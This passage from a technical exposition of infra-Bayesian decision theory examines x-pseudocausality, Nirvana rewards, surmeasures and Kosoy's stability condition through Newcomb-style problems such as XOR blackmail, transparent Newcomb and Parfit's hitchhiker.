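Suppose the chance of exposure is at least x × d(P, Q), where Q is the member of Θ(π) closest to P. We can split Q into the part it shares with P and the remainder.

1. The shared part is compatible with π, so the agent keeps its utility from this part even if the prediction is wrong.
2. The rest of Q has total probability d(P, Q). After the cap, it contributes at most x × d(P, Q) to the value of a correct prediction.
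3. The reward for exposing the error contributes at least that much, so the wrong prediction does no harm.

For the other direction, suppose first that Q is the only member of Θ(π). Let U be x on every history that is more probable under Q than under P, and 0 on the rest. The wrong prediction then reduces the agent's ordinary utility by exactly x × d(P, Q), so the inequality can hold only if the chance of exposure is at least x × d(P, Q).

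This argument is not enough if Θ(π) has several members, because the worst one may change with the utility function. *Proofs Theorems 6 8 Propositions 2 3* handles the general case by letting the reward offset probability removed from Q. If x is one third, for instance, one unit of reward offsets the removal of three units of probability. The x-pseudocausality condition then implies that some Q in Θ(π) can be turned into P using an amount of reward no greater than the chance of exposure.

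The scale also connects the earlier conditions for problems with finitely many policies and one known distribution for each. Such a problem satisfies the condition with x = 1 exactly when it is formally causal, and with some x above 0 exactly when it meets the original support condition. The second equivalence holds because only a wrong prediction that changes what happens and has no chance of exposure can rule out every positive x. Appel's 2020 *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gave Nirvana infinite reward, so the size of a positive chance of exposure did not matter.

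### The judgement of Anubis

Appel illustrates the trade-off with an agent that dies in Egypt and comes before the god Anubis. If Anubis favours the agent, it goes to the afterlife; otherwise, the monster Ammit devours it. Anubis judges the agent entirely on what it would do in a situation that arises in the afterlife with only a small probability ε.

Suppose the situation is finding an unattended offering and ε is 1%, so even an agent that Anubis condemns has a 1% chance of slipping into the afterlife and finding the offering. The afterlife has utility 0.9 and being eaten has utility 0. An agent that would leave the offering alone gets 0.9 if Anubis predicts this correctly. If he expects it to steal, Ammit eats the agent 99% of the time. In the other 1%, the agent proves him wrong and receives Nirvana, which has utility 1, so its expected utility is 0.01, far below 0.9.

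One way to avoid the problem is to limit how much depends on the prediction. Suppose Anubis condemns an agent he expects to steal only with probability δ, and otherwise treats it like any other. The wrong prediction then changes what happens with probability ε + δ, and the largest possible x is ε/(ε + δ):

| Chance that expected theft leads to condemnation (δ) | Chance of exposure (ε) | Total variation distance | Largest x |
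|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |

The condition therefore allows a predictor to respond to what an agent would do in an unlikely situation, provided that the response is correspondingly small. A prediction can have a large effect only if the agent has a large chance of proving it wrong.

The other way is to make ordinary outcomes matter less compared with Nirvana. If the afterlife has a utility of only 0.01, the agent gets 0.01 whether the prediction is right or wrong. It no longer has a reason to fear a mistake by Anubis, even if his verdict depends entirely on the prediction.

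### Scores for the standard problems

The largest x for a problem is the lowest ratio of the chance of exposure to the total variation distance, over all pairs of policies with different distributions. The scores below are unpublished calculations from Appel's definition, using the distributions in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* where it covers the problem. The last column applies the uncapped inequality to the problem's own payoffs, scaled so the worst has utility 0 and the best has utility 1.

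| Problem | Pair of policies with the lowest ratio | Chance of exposure | Distance | Largest x | Do the actual payoffs satisfy the inequality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Either policy, with the other predicted | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Either policy, with the other predicted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Self-coordination | Always press A; predicted to press A on heads and B on tails | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
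| XOR blackmail, 1% chance of termites | Pay; predicted to refuse | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Full-dependent transparent Newcomb, a two-boxer's box filled with probability ε | One-box on full, two-box on empty; predicted always to two-box | ε | 1 | ε | No, unless ε is at least 0.999 |
| Full-dependent transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor | One-box on full, two-box on empty; predicted always to two-box | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
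| Empty-dependent transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor | Always two-box; predicted to two-box on full and one-box on empty | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

A score of 0 means that no permitted x works, since x must be above 0.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent can expose a wrong prediction only on tails, but the distance is still 1. The prediction determines what happens on heads and the agent's action determines what happens on tails, so there are no histories in common.

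In XOR blackmail, the ratio is 0.99 if the predictor wrongly expects a refuser to pay and 0.01 if she wrongly expects a payer to refuse. The score is the lower of the two, 0.01.

In the noisy transparent game, if an agent one-boxes on seeing a full box but the predictor expects two-boxing, the agent can expose the misprediction only when the box is full by mistake, which has probability ε. Other pairs of policies have a ratio of 1. For example, if a two-boxer faces a predictor who expects one-boxing, the box is certainly full and the agent takes both boxes, exposing the misprediction.

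### Harmless changes count against a problem

XOR blackmail and the noisy transparent game with ε = 1% have the same score, but wrong predictions have opposite effects in them. In the transparent game, an agent with the policy "one-box on full, two-box on empty" gets a utility of about 0.999 if the prediction is correct, but only about 0.011 if the predictor expects it always to two-box, even with the reward for exposing the error. In XOR blackmail, an agent that pays does better if the predictor expects it to refuse.

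The total variation distance cannot show this difference, because it measures how much the outcome changes, not whether the change is good or bad. A low score means some utility function would make a wrong prediction harmful. For XOR blackmail, such a function has to rank "no letter, $0" below paying or losing the house, which is the reverse of what the agent wants.

The score also gets worse as termites get rarer. If the chance of termites, t, is below one half, the largest x is t. With the 0.4% chance of a scandal in Soares and Fallenstein's version, the largest x would be 0.004. But the actual payoffs satisfy the inequality for every t, including 1%.

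The empty-dependent game is a more extreme case. An agent that always two-boxes gets $1,000 if the prediction is correct. If the predictor wrongly expects it to one-box on seeing an empty box, she fills the box and the agent takes $1,001,000. The agent then never sees an empty box, so it cannot expose her error and the score is 0. But it has no reason to expose an error that benefits it.

Even a fairly high score doesn't guarantee that a problem is safe. Counterfactual mugging and the self-coordination problem both score 0.5. In counterfactual mugging, a wrong prediction raises the utility of an agent that pays from 0.5 to about 0.505. In the self-coordination problem, a wrong prediction can change the agent's choice.

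Button C always pays $3, while A and B pay $4 only if the agent would press the same button on both sides of the coin. Let $4 have utility 1, $3 utility 0.75 and $0 utility 0. The policy of always pressing A is worth 1 if Omega predicts it correctly. If Omega expects A on heads and B on tails, the agent gets nothing on heads and exposes the error on tails, for an average of 0.5. Always pressing C is worth at least 0.75 whatever Omega predicts. An agent that allows for wrong predictions therefore presses C in a single game, although always pressing A would earn more.

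Testing every utility function makes the result depend only on the agent's beliefs, so a belief function with a high x remains safe if the agent's goals change. Someone who cares about only one set of payoffs doesn't need such a strong condition. Stability, which is tied to those payoffs, does not penalise XOR blackmail.

### Shrinking the range of utilities

The agent can still choose well when the score is low. If a belief function is x-pseudocausal and every ordinary outcome has a utility between 0 and x, the cap has no effect, so no wrong prediction can be worse than a correct one. *Proofs Theorems 6 8 Propositions 2 3* uses this to show that allowing wrong predictions leaves the value of every policy unchanged. The agent can therefore use the causal form of the problem, with Nirvana as an ordinary outcome, and still rank policies as it did under its original beliefs.

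We can make any bounded utility function fit by multiplying it by x. This doesn't change the agent's preferences among ordinary outcomes, but it makes Nirvana worth more relative to them. In the self-coordination problem, multiplying by 0.5 gives $4 a utility of 0.5 and $3 a utility of 0.375. Always pressing A is then worth 0.5 whether Omega is right or wrong, while always pressing C is worth 0.375, so the agent presses A.

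Appel gives a similar calculation for Parfit's story of the driver in the desert. The driver is right 99% of the time, death has utility 0, surviving after paying has utility 0.4, and surviving without paying has utility 0.5. Instead of shrinking these utilities, Appel raises the reward for refuting the driver, which has the same effect:

| Utility of Nirvana | Worst case for paying | Worst case for refusing |
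|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.396 | 0.005 |

With a reward of 1, the traveller still prefers to pay, but only because 0.01 happens to be more than 0.005. If the traveller also had a safe option with a utility of 0.02, they would choose it over paying, which is actually worth 0.396. The larger reward prevents this mistake.

The largest x in this case is 1/99, since the traveller has a 1% chance of exposing the error and the total variation distance is 0.99. The guarantee that wrong predictions do no harm requires Nirvana to be worth at least 99 times the best ordinary outcome, or 49.5, though 39.6 is enough for these payoffs. The gap is much larger in XOR blackmail, where the guarantee requires a reward 100 times the best ordinary outcome, but a reward equal to that outcome is enough.

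The drawback is that the agent becomes more eager to do whatever it thought it would not do. In the nuclear example, the agent would launch only if it gave more than 90% weight to the hypothesis that rules out launching. Multiplying all ordinary utilities by 0.01 lowers the value of holding back from 0.9 to 0.009, so the agent then launches if that weight is just over 0.9%.

The agent also needs one scale for all its hypotheses, because it averages their values. It must therefore use a scale small enough for the problem with the lowest x on every other problem it considers, including those in which wrong predictions were never harmful. If the agent allows for predictors whose mistakes are harder and harder to expose, there may be no positive scale small enough for all of them.

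Multiplying utilities by x is equivalent to adding (1 − x)/x to the loss of every ordinary outcome and then rescaling. For x = 0.01, the added loss is 99. This constant can affect the agent's choice because a contradiction still counts as zero loss, so adding to every other loss makes contradictions more attractive. Kosoy calls this an odd property of the infra-Bayesian rule, since such a constant makes no difference in causal, evidential or functional decision theory. Kosoy suggests that the dependence may be an unavoidable consequence of learning, which requires bounded losses, but has not yet worked out the argument.

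Repeating a game can also help, because it gives the agent more chances to expose a wrong prediction. But neither repetition nor a larger reward helps against the perfect predictor in the full-dependent game, where the chance of exposure is zero.

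## Perfect predictors and the attempted repairs

A predictor who never errs can leave an agent with no chance of proving a false prediction wrong, as in the full-dependent transparent Newcomb problem. In that case, even an arbitrarily large reward for refuting the predictor doesn't help. In 2020, Appel considered four possible repairs. The agent can assume that the predictor sometimes errs, explore at random, allow for outcomes of infinitesimal probability, or keep acausal beliefs but stop describing them as a set of environments.

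### Parfit's hitchhiker

The same failure occurs in a story that originally had no supernatural predictor. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, to be paid when they arrive. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. The driver knows this too, so Parfit spends the night in the desert. He cannot solve the problem by deciding to keep his promise, because he cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do.

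Parfit concludes that he would be better off if he were trustworthy. Someone who thinks it irrational to act against one's own interests can accept this. On that view, it is rational to become someone who would pay, even though paying is irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the ride costs $1,000, that being left to die is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, and that the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. A traveller who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. One who would refuse has an expected loss of $990,000. The problem differs in structure from the full-dependent transparent Newcomb problem only in that a traveller left in the desert has nothing more to decide, so there are two policies instead of four.

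Now suppose the driver is never wrong. On Appel's scale, death has utility 0, and survival has utility 0.4 with payment and 0.5 without. A policy of paying therefore yields 0.4, but a pseudocausal agent must consider death possible even if it would pay, so the policy's worst case is 0. The agent sees no guaranteed benefit in becoming the trustworthy person Parfit recommends.

The agent is no better off if it finds itself in the city. Updating on an observation requires a positive scale factor, which roughly corresponds to the observation's probability. Here the factor is zero, because the agent considers it possible that it will die in the desert whatever its policy. If this is the agent's only hypothesis, it has no updated belief to base its choice on. If it has other hypotheses, updating eliminates this one, and the choice depends on what the others imply about paying.

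### The jump at zero error

The agent's valuation of paying depends on the driver's error rate ε and on the utility of Nirvana. Suppose the driver makes the right decision with probability 1 − ε, whichever policy the traveller has. If she correctly expects payment, paying is worth (1 − ε) × 0.4. If she wrongly expects refusal, the traveller reaches the city with probability ε and refutes her by paying. The worst case for paying is the lower of these two values:

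| Error rate | Actual value of paying | Worst case, Nirvana worth 1 | Worst case, Nirvana worth 100 | Worst case, Nirvana infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.396 | 0.01 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| 0.1% | 0.3996 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.3996 |
| 0.01% | 0.39996 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.39996 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an infinite Nirvana reward, the agent correctly values paying at every error rate ε above zero. At an error rate of zero, its valuation drops from almost 0.4 to 0, although the actual value of paying hardly changes. A finite reward removes this jump, but only because the agent already undervalues paying when errors are rare. To make a wrong prediction harmless, the reward must be at least 0.4 × (1 − ε)/ε, which is about 4,000 for an error rate of 0.01% and 400,000 for one in a million.

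The jump also appears in how much the agent would pay to avoid information. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, which they find alarming because a rational agent should not expect to be harmed by learning something. A pseudocausal agent that faces a perfect predictor has the same weakness. If it can see the boxes, no policy guarantees it more than $1,000. If it wears a blindfold, and the predictor bases her decision on what it will do blindfolded, the game becomes the opaque Newcomb problem, where one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. The agent would therefore pay almost $999,000 for the blindfold. With an infinite reward and an error rate of one in a billion, it would pay next to nothing.

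*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, published in *Erkenntnis*, argues that it is irrational to think it matters whether the predictor in the original problem is infallible, and attributes the temptation to think so to a well-documented cognitive illusion. Pseudocausality passes this test in the opaque version, where the agent one-boxes with both a perfect and a nearly perfect predictor, but fails a similar test in the transparent version. The difference between a tiny chance of exposing a mistake and no chance at all has almost no effect on what the agent can expect to earn, though a defender of pseudocausality could reply that the difference is still real.

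### Assuming that the predictor sometimes errs

The simplest repair is to deny that the error rate is ever exactly zero. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that two calculators computing the same sum can give different answers if, say, a cosmic ray strikes one. A predictor's model of the agent is no more reliable than that. If the agent believes the predictor has a small nonzero error rate and assigns infinite utility to Nirvana, it one-boxes when the box is full and pays the driver.

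The predictor's mistakes help only if she sometimes fills the box for an agent who would two-box on seeing it full, as she does in the noisy game in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. If her only mistake is sometimes leaving the box empty for an agent who would one-box on seeing it full, an agent who would always two-box is still certain to find an empty box and receive $1,000. The condition therefore still adds this outcome to the beliefs about "one-box on full, two-box on empty". Likewise, the driver must occasionally rescue someone who would refuse to pay, since occasionally abandoning honest people doesn't help the traveller.

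This repair keeps the condition but changes the agent's description of the world so that the troublesome situation has a positive probability. If predictors do make such mistakes, the new description is more accurate, and the agent loses nothing by adopting it. If the predictor is perfect, the agent holds a false belief that still leads it to the better choice.

However, someone could assume noise to excuse almost any omission. In the example of the green or red light, giving green even a one-in-a-million chance under the policy of pressing left lets the agent ignore the red light when it considers pressing right. If simple wiring controls the light, there is no justification for assuming that chance. Adding noise therefore preserves the purpose of the condition only when there is independent reason to believe the noise exists. The graded condition, x-pseudocausality, offers some protection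 because it would give almost no weight to such a small chance of exposure.

A small error rate also does little for an agent with a bounded reward in a single game. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* overcomes this by letting the agent play many rounds.

### Letting exploration expose the prediction

Appel's second repair keeps the predictor perfect and makes the agent unreliable instead. The agent forms an intention, and a coin then decides whether it carries the intention out or does the opposite. The history records what the agent intended as well as what it did. In the full-dependent game, each round has the following steps:

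1. Omega has a fixed prediction of what the agent intends to do on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one.
2. A biased coin comes up "explore" with probability ε and "act as normal" otherwise. Omega knows the result.
3. On a normal round, Omega fills the box if it expects the agent to intend one-boxing on full. On an exploration round, Omega does the reverse, because it knows that the agent will do the opposite of what it intends.
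4. The agent sees the box and forms its intention. If this differs from the prediction, the agent goes to Nirvana.

Suppose the agent intends to one-box on full and two-box on empty, but Omega expects it always to intend two-boxing. On a normal round, the box is empty and the agent two-boxes as predicted, so nothing reveals the error. On an exploration round, Omega expects the agent to end up taking one box, so it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one. The coin makes it reach for both, but its intention has already contradicted the prediction, so it goes to Nirvana.

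Under any policy, the agent now sees a full box on some rounds and an empty box on others. Any difference between two policies therefore shows up with positive probability, so the game satisfies pseudocausality.

Exploration has a direct cost, because the agent sometimes does the opposite of what it thinks best. With a 1% exploration rate and a correct prediction, the game has these results:

| Intended policy | Normal round (99%) | Exploration round (1%) | Average |
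|---|---|---|---|
| One-box on full, two-box on empty | Full, one-box, $1,000,000 | Empty, one-box, $0 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | Empty, two-box, $1,000 | Full, one-box, $1,000,000 | $10,990 |

The better policy earns $10,000 less on average than it would without exploration. Exploration also gives a hitchhiker who intends to pay a 1% chance of death, because on an exploration round the driver foresees that they would refuse and leaves them behind.

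With an infinite reward, the agent can make this risk as small as it likes, as long as it isn't zero, but a finite reward sets a minimum. If Nirvana is worth 100, the traveller must explore at least 0.4% of the time to make a wrong prediction harmless. If Nirvana is worth 1, the required rate is about 29%, which would be unreasonably high for the sake of a ride.

The repair also depends on Omega knowing how the coin landed. If Omega based its decision only on the agent's intentions, an agent it expected to intend to two-box would find an empty box every round. The coin might reverse what the agent did with the empty box, but the agent would never see a full one, so its intention about full boxes would never be tested.

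Even so, exploration preserves the condition's original purpose well. A light controlled by wiring does not respond to the agent's coin, so a distribution that makes red certain still gives green a probability of zero, and the agent must allow for green under both policies. Exploration helps only when whatever controls the situation anticipates the agent's random behaviour, as a perfect predictor of its actions would.

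### Why the order of limits matters

One could try to keep the predictor perfect by treating her as the limit of predictors who make fewer and fewer mistakes. Appel tries this in a version of the full-dependent game with $1 in the small box and $100 in the large one. The agent knows only that the error rate is above zero and at most 1%.

This set of environments is not closed, because it contains error rates arbitrarily close to zero but not zero itself. Infra-Bayesian theory usually works with closed sets, which ensure that a worst case exists. Adding the missing limit points is normally harmless, because the utility at a limit point equals the limit of the utilities. This equality fails with an infinite reward. If the predictor wrongly expects two-boxing from an agent who would one-box on full and two-box on empty, the agent's expected utility is infinite at every positive error rate, but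 at zero the agent gets only $1.

The result therefore depends on when one adds the limit points. One can add them to the set of environments and then translate these into beliefs about each policy, leaving out any case with a chance of Nirvana. Or one can translate first and then add the limit points to the set for each policy. For the policy "one-box on full, two-box on empty", the two methods lead to different beliefs:

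| Order | Limit points added | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Add limits, then translate | Certainly full, one-box, $100; certainly empty, two-box, $1 | $1 |
| Translate, then add limits | Certainly full, one-box, $100 | $99.01 |

With the first method, the limit environments include one with a perfect predictor who wrongly expects two-boxing. The agent has no chance of reaching Nirvana there, so the translation keeps the empty box. With the second method, the translation removes the wrong prediction at every positive error rate, leaving only correct predictions, whose limit is a full box. The worst case is an error rate of 1%, which gives 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01.

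The second method gives the desired answer, but the result is still not pseudocausal. The beliefs about always two-boxing now include "certainly empty, two-box, $1" as a limit. This distribution also fits the policy "one-box on full, two-box on empty", but the beliefs about that policy don't include it.

Appel thinks the first method fails because it allows the wrong kind of limit. A distribution without Nirvana should count as a limit only of other distributions without Nirvana. Otherwise the imagined adversary who picks the worst case can take the limit of a sequence of distributions it would always avoid and get one that hurts the agent.

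### Outcomes of infinitesimal probability

The third repair uses surmeasures to build this restriction into the mathematics. A surmeasure is an ordinary measure together with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive measure must be labelled "possible". One with zero measure may have either label, and if it is labelled "possible", its probability is written 0⁺, an infinitesimal.

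In the limit of the noisy games, an agent who would one-box on seeing a full box, but whom the predictor expects to two-box, finds the box empty with probability 1 and gets $1. With probability 0⁺, the box is full, and the agent one-boxes and reaches Nirvana. Appel counts any possible Nirvana as infinitely good, however small its probability, so this case cannot be the worst, and the policy keeps its full value of $100. Similarly, the hitchhiker who would pay has an infinitesimal chance of refuting a driver who expects refusal, so paying keeps its value of 0.4.

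Appel describes this idea in three ways. The first adds surmeasures to the space of measures. The second changes the topology, which determines which sequences converge. In the new topology, called the surtopology, the measures with m(h) = 0 form an open set for each history h that ends in Nirvana. A sequence of measures that all give h positive probability therefore cannot converge to one that gives it probability zero.

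The third description, the surmetric, changes the distance between measures. For pairs (m₁, b₁) and (m₂, b₂), where b is utility the agent is sure to get, the distance is

max { d(m₁, m₂) + |b₁ − b₂|, γᵗ }

Here d is the usual distance between measures, γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that is possible under one measure and impossible under the other. If the measures agree about which of these histories are possible, the second term is zero. If γ is 0.9 and t is 2, a game with any positive error rate, even one in a trillion, is at least 0.81 away from the game with no errors.

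Appel proved that the three descriptions agree. The surmetric produces the surtopology, and completing the original space under the surmetric gives exactly the surmeasures. Completing a space means adding a limit for every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another. The noisy games form such a sequence, because the same Nirvana histories are possible in all of them and their probabilities converge. But the game with no errors is at least 0.81 away from each of them, so the sequence has no limit among ordinary measures. The completion adds a limit in which the agent has a 0⁺ chance of Nirvana.

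The theorem shows that surmeasures follow naturally from requiring that a possible Nirvana stay possible in the limit. It gives no reason to believe that a perfect predictor leaves the agent an infinitesimal chance of proving her wrong. Two descriptions of the world can assign the same probability to everything the agent might observe and differ only in whether they label an event of measure zero as possible. The agent could never learn from observation which label is right, yet the label can determine which policy it chooses.

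The repair also needs Nirvana to have infinite utility. In Appel's 2021 theory, Nirvana has a utility of 1, and an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward adds nothing to a policy's value, so an agent using this theory would still be indifferent between paying the driver and refusing.

Most importantly, surmeasures again let a difference between policies at probability zero determine what the agent considers possible, which pseudocausality was meant to prevent. In the case of the light, one can attach a 0⁺ chance of green to "certainly red" and send the agent to Nirvana if it then presses the right button instead of the left. This lets the agent ignore the red light whenever it plans to press right.

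### Keeping acausal beliefs

The last option is to state the agent's beliefs about each policy directly, without deriving them from a set of environments. Appel regards Parfit's hitchhiker with a driver who predicts perfectly as an entirely sound decision problem when it is stated this way. The agent is certain that it will survive if its policy is to pay and die if its policy is to refuse.

The agent can also update these beliefs sensibly once it has reached the city. Being left behind has utility zero, so it adds nothing to the value of either policy. If the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With a perfect driver, these values are 0.4 and 0. The agent pays because, if its policy were to refuse, it would almost certainly not have reached the city.

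Using acausal beliefs means giving up the causal form, which Appel considers more promising for finding a practical algorithm. Acausal beliefs also don't prevent the mistake with the light, since they allow the agent to drop "certainly red" from its beliefs about one button without giving a reason.

The choice between surmeasures and plain acausal beliefs is largely a matter of presentation. Appel proved that one can translate any acausal belief function into a set of environments with infinitesimal chances of Nirvana, and that removing every case with a possible Nirvana recovers the original beliefs exactly. The agent makes the same choices either way. Surmeasures suit someone who prefers to think in terms of environments, but they restrict the agent's beliefs no more than acausal belief functions do.

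## Stability, a condition that depends on the payoffs

The empty-dependent transparent Newcomb problem violates pseudocausality, but the violation never leads the agent to a worse choice. Kosoy's stability condition uses the agent's payoffs to separate harmless violations like this one from harmful ones. The condition is part of Disambiguative Decision Theory, Kosoy's 2025 formulation of the decision theory that comes from infra-Bayesianism.

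### One belief for all policies

A belief function gives the agent a separate set of distributions for each policy. In Disambiguative Decision Theory, the agent has a single belief B about complete histories, which include its own actions. B is a supracontribution, so the measures in it may total less than one. To score a policy π, the agent deletes every history that conflicts with π and takes the greatest expected loss over what remains:

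D(π) = max { Σ P(h)L(h) : P ∈ B }

The sum runs over the histories compatible with π. The agent chooses a policy with the lowest D(π). The theory gets its name from the deletion step, because deleting the conflicting histories removes B's ambiguity about which policy the agent has.

When the rules of a game are known, each policy σ leads to one distribution P_σ. Kosoy builds B from all these distributions, their mixtures and every smaller measure. The mixtures and smaller measures never raise the maximum, so it is enough to check each P_σ. In the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, B contains "one-box, $1,000,000", with a loss of 0, and "two-box, $1,000", with a loss of 1. When the agent considers an action, it deletes the history in which it takes the other one. It therefore expects a loss of 0 from one-boxing and 1 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes.

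For a known game, the arithmetic is the same as in the construction where Nirvana has a utility of 1. But B need not come from known rules, since the disambiguative agent could in principle learn it. The agent needs only B, whereas a functional decision theorist has to know what would happen under each policy, and Kosoy doubts that anyone can give those counterfactuals a strict meaning.

Kosoy still uses functional decision theory as the standard of comparison. Let F(π) be the expected loss of π under its own distribution P_π, that is, the agent's expected loss when the prediction is correct. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a lower F. Since P_π is in B and gives all its probability to histories compatible with π, D(π) is at least F(π).

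In a formally causal problem, D(π) equals F(π), because P_σ and P_π agree on every history compatible with both policies. A wrong prediction σ therefore contributes only part of the loss that π has anyway, so it cannot raise the maximum above F(π). In other problems, D(π) can exceed F(π), and the agent may reject an optimal policy because of a prediction that would never be made about that policy.

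### Pseudocausality implies stability

Kosoy states both conditions for problems with one known distribution per policy:

- A problem is pseudocausal if, for all policies π and π′, supp(P_π) ⊆ C(π′) implies P_π = P_π′.
- A problem is stable if there is an optimal policy π* such that every policy π with supp(P_π) ⊆ C(π*) is also optimal.

The first is the 2020 condition applied to sets with one member. The second compares distributions only with the policy π*, and lets them differ from P_π* as long as they are no worse.

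To test a game for stability, we take each optimal policy and look for a worse policy whose distribution fits it. The game is stable if there is at least one optimal policy for which no such worse policy exists.

Every pseudocausal problem is stable. The proof is short, assuming that there are finitely many policies:

1. Some policy π* has the lowest expected loss, so it is optimal.
2. Let π be any policy with supp(P_π) ⊆ C(π*). By pseudocausality, P_π = P_π*.
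3. The two policies therefore have the same expected loss, so π is optimal too.

The argument works for any optimal policy and any loss function. So every optimal policy in a pseudocausal problem passes the stability test, and the problem stays stable even if the agent's goals change.

Kosoy states the implication the other way round, writing that any stable problem is obviously pseudocausal and that the converse is false. This must be a slip, because Kosoy introduces stability as the weaker condition and later classifies the empty-dependent game as stable but not pseudocausal.

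### The empty-dependent game

In this game, a perfect predictor leaves box B empty if and only if she predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. Let the loss be 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000 and 1 for $1,000. For each plan, the third column of the table lists any other outcome that fits the plan but results from a different one.

| Plan | Outcome if correctly predicted | Different outcome that also fits | F | D |
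|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box on full, one-box on empty | Full, one-box, $1,000,000 | None | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One-box on full, two-box on empty | Empty, two-box, $1,000 | Full, one-box, $1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-box on full, one-box on empty | Full, two-box, $1,001,000 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box on full, two-box on empty | Empty, two-box, $1,000 | Full, two-box, $1,001,000 | 1 | 1 |

The two entries in the third column violate pseudocausality. For instance, "full, two-box, $1,001,000" fits the plan of always two-boxing, but someone with that plan always finds an empty box.

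The only optimal plan is to two-box on a full box and one-box on an empty one. No other plan's outcome fits it, so the game is stable. Both violations concern plans that already have the highest possible loss, and they add an outcome better than the one those plans lead to. The scores in the last two columns therefore match, and the agent picks the optimal plan in a single game.

An evidential decision theorist who decides after seeing the box cannot evaluate one-boxing on an empty box, because an agent who would one-box in that case has no chance of seeing an empty box. For the disambiguative agent, an impossible combination adds nothing to the score.

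### Why the full-dependent game is unstable

With a perfect predictor, the full-dependent game has two optimal plans, "always one-box" and "one-box on full, two-box on empty", which both earn $1,000,000. The outcomes that break pseudocausality in this game also make it unstable, because each results from a worse plan but is also consistent with an optimal one. "Empty, one-box, $0" is consistent with the first optimal plan, and "empty, two-box, $1,000" with the second.

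Kosoy simplifies both games by fixing the choice that every theory agrees on. In the empty-dependent game the agent must two-box on a full box, and in the full-dependent game it must two-box on an empty one. That leaves two policies in each game, and the games turn out to be mirror images:

| Game | Outcome of the better policy | Outcome of the worse policy | Outcome that fits both policies |
|---|---|---|---|
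| Empty-dependent | Full, two-box, $1,001,000 | Empty, two-box, $1,000 | Full, two-box, $1,001,000 |
| Full-dependent | Full, one-box, $1,000,000 | Empty, two-box, $1,000 | Empty, two-box, $1,000 |

In each game, one outcome fits both policies, so pseudocausality fails. Stability fails only if that shared outcome is the bad one, because the agent then cannot rule it out by adopting the better policy. In the game with the blackmailer who threatens only people who would pay, the shared outcome is the good one, "no threat, $0", while in Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver it is the bad one, death in the desert. This dependence on the payoffs formalizes Appel's distinction between preventing a bad situation and bringing about a good one.

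### How a change of payoffs changes the verdict

Changing the payoffs can affect stability but not pseudocausality, which depends only on how probable each history is under each policy. Suppose that in the empty-dependent game a full box B contains a bill for $1,000,000 instead of a prize, while the predictor follows the same rule as before. Now the agent wants an empty box. The optimal plans are the two that two-box on empty, and each earns $1,000. But "full, one-box, −$1,000,000" fits one of them and "full, two-box, −$999,000" fits the other, so the game has become unstable. The same substitution makes the full-dependent game stable.

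A difference of one dollar can also decide the matter. Take again the version of the full-dependent game in which the agent can leave with a fixed sum before it sees the boxes, and vary the sum:

| Sum for leaving | Best possible result | Stable? | What the agent does | Amount forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,000,000 | No | Leaves | $998,000 |
| $999,999 | $1,000,000 | No | Leaves | $1 |
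| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes | Leaves | $0 |

In the last row, leaving is one of several optimal policies and no other policy is worse, so the game meets the definition. The agent undervalues staying just as much as before, but this no longer lowers its payoff. Stability is therefore a yes-or-no test for whether an error can arise, and when a game fails it, the agent may lose almost everything or almost nothing.

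Stability is also weaker than pseudocausality as a safeguard against careless beliefs. In a new version of the green or red light, a red light brings a prize with utility 1. On green, the left button yields 0.2 and the right button 0.5. The agent is certain that the light will be red if its policy is "left on green" and green if its policy is "right on green".

These beliefs are stable because "left on green" looks optimal and the other policy's distribution includes a press of the right button, which does not fit "left on green". But if simple wiring controls the light, the agent has no reason to expect the prize under one policy and not the other, and it has planned to press the worse button. The beliefs violate pseudocausality, since "certainly red" fits both policies. Stability rules out dropping a bad possibility from the agent's beliefs about its best policy, but not dropping a good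 possibility from its beliefs about a rival policy.

Such beliefs are correct if a perfect predictor turns the light red only for agents who would press left on green. The empty-dependent game has the same structure, with the full box in place of the red light. Any condition loose enough to allow the game will also allow the mistake, unless the condition depends on how the light works.

### One word for three conditions

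*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, also from 2025, calls a problem "pseudocausal" if it has an optimal policy such that every policy whose distribution fits that policy is also optimal. Kosoy defines stability in the same way, word for word. Appel (2021) uses "pseudocausality" for a much stronger condition, under which a wrong prediction must do no harm for any utility function with values between 0 and 1. When each policy has one known distribution, this stronger condition is equivalent to formal causality.

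The standard problems come out as follows under the three meanings:

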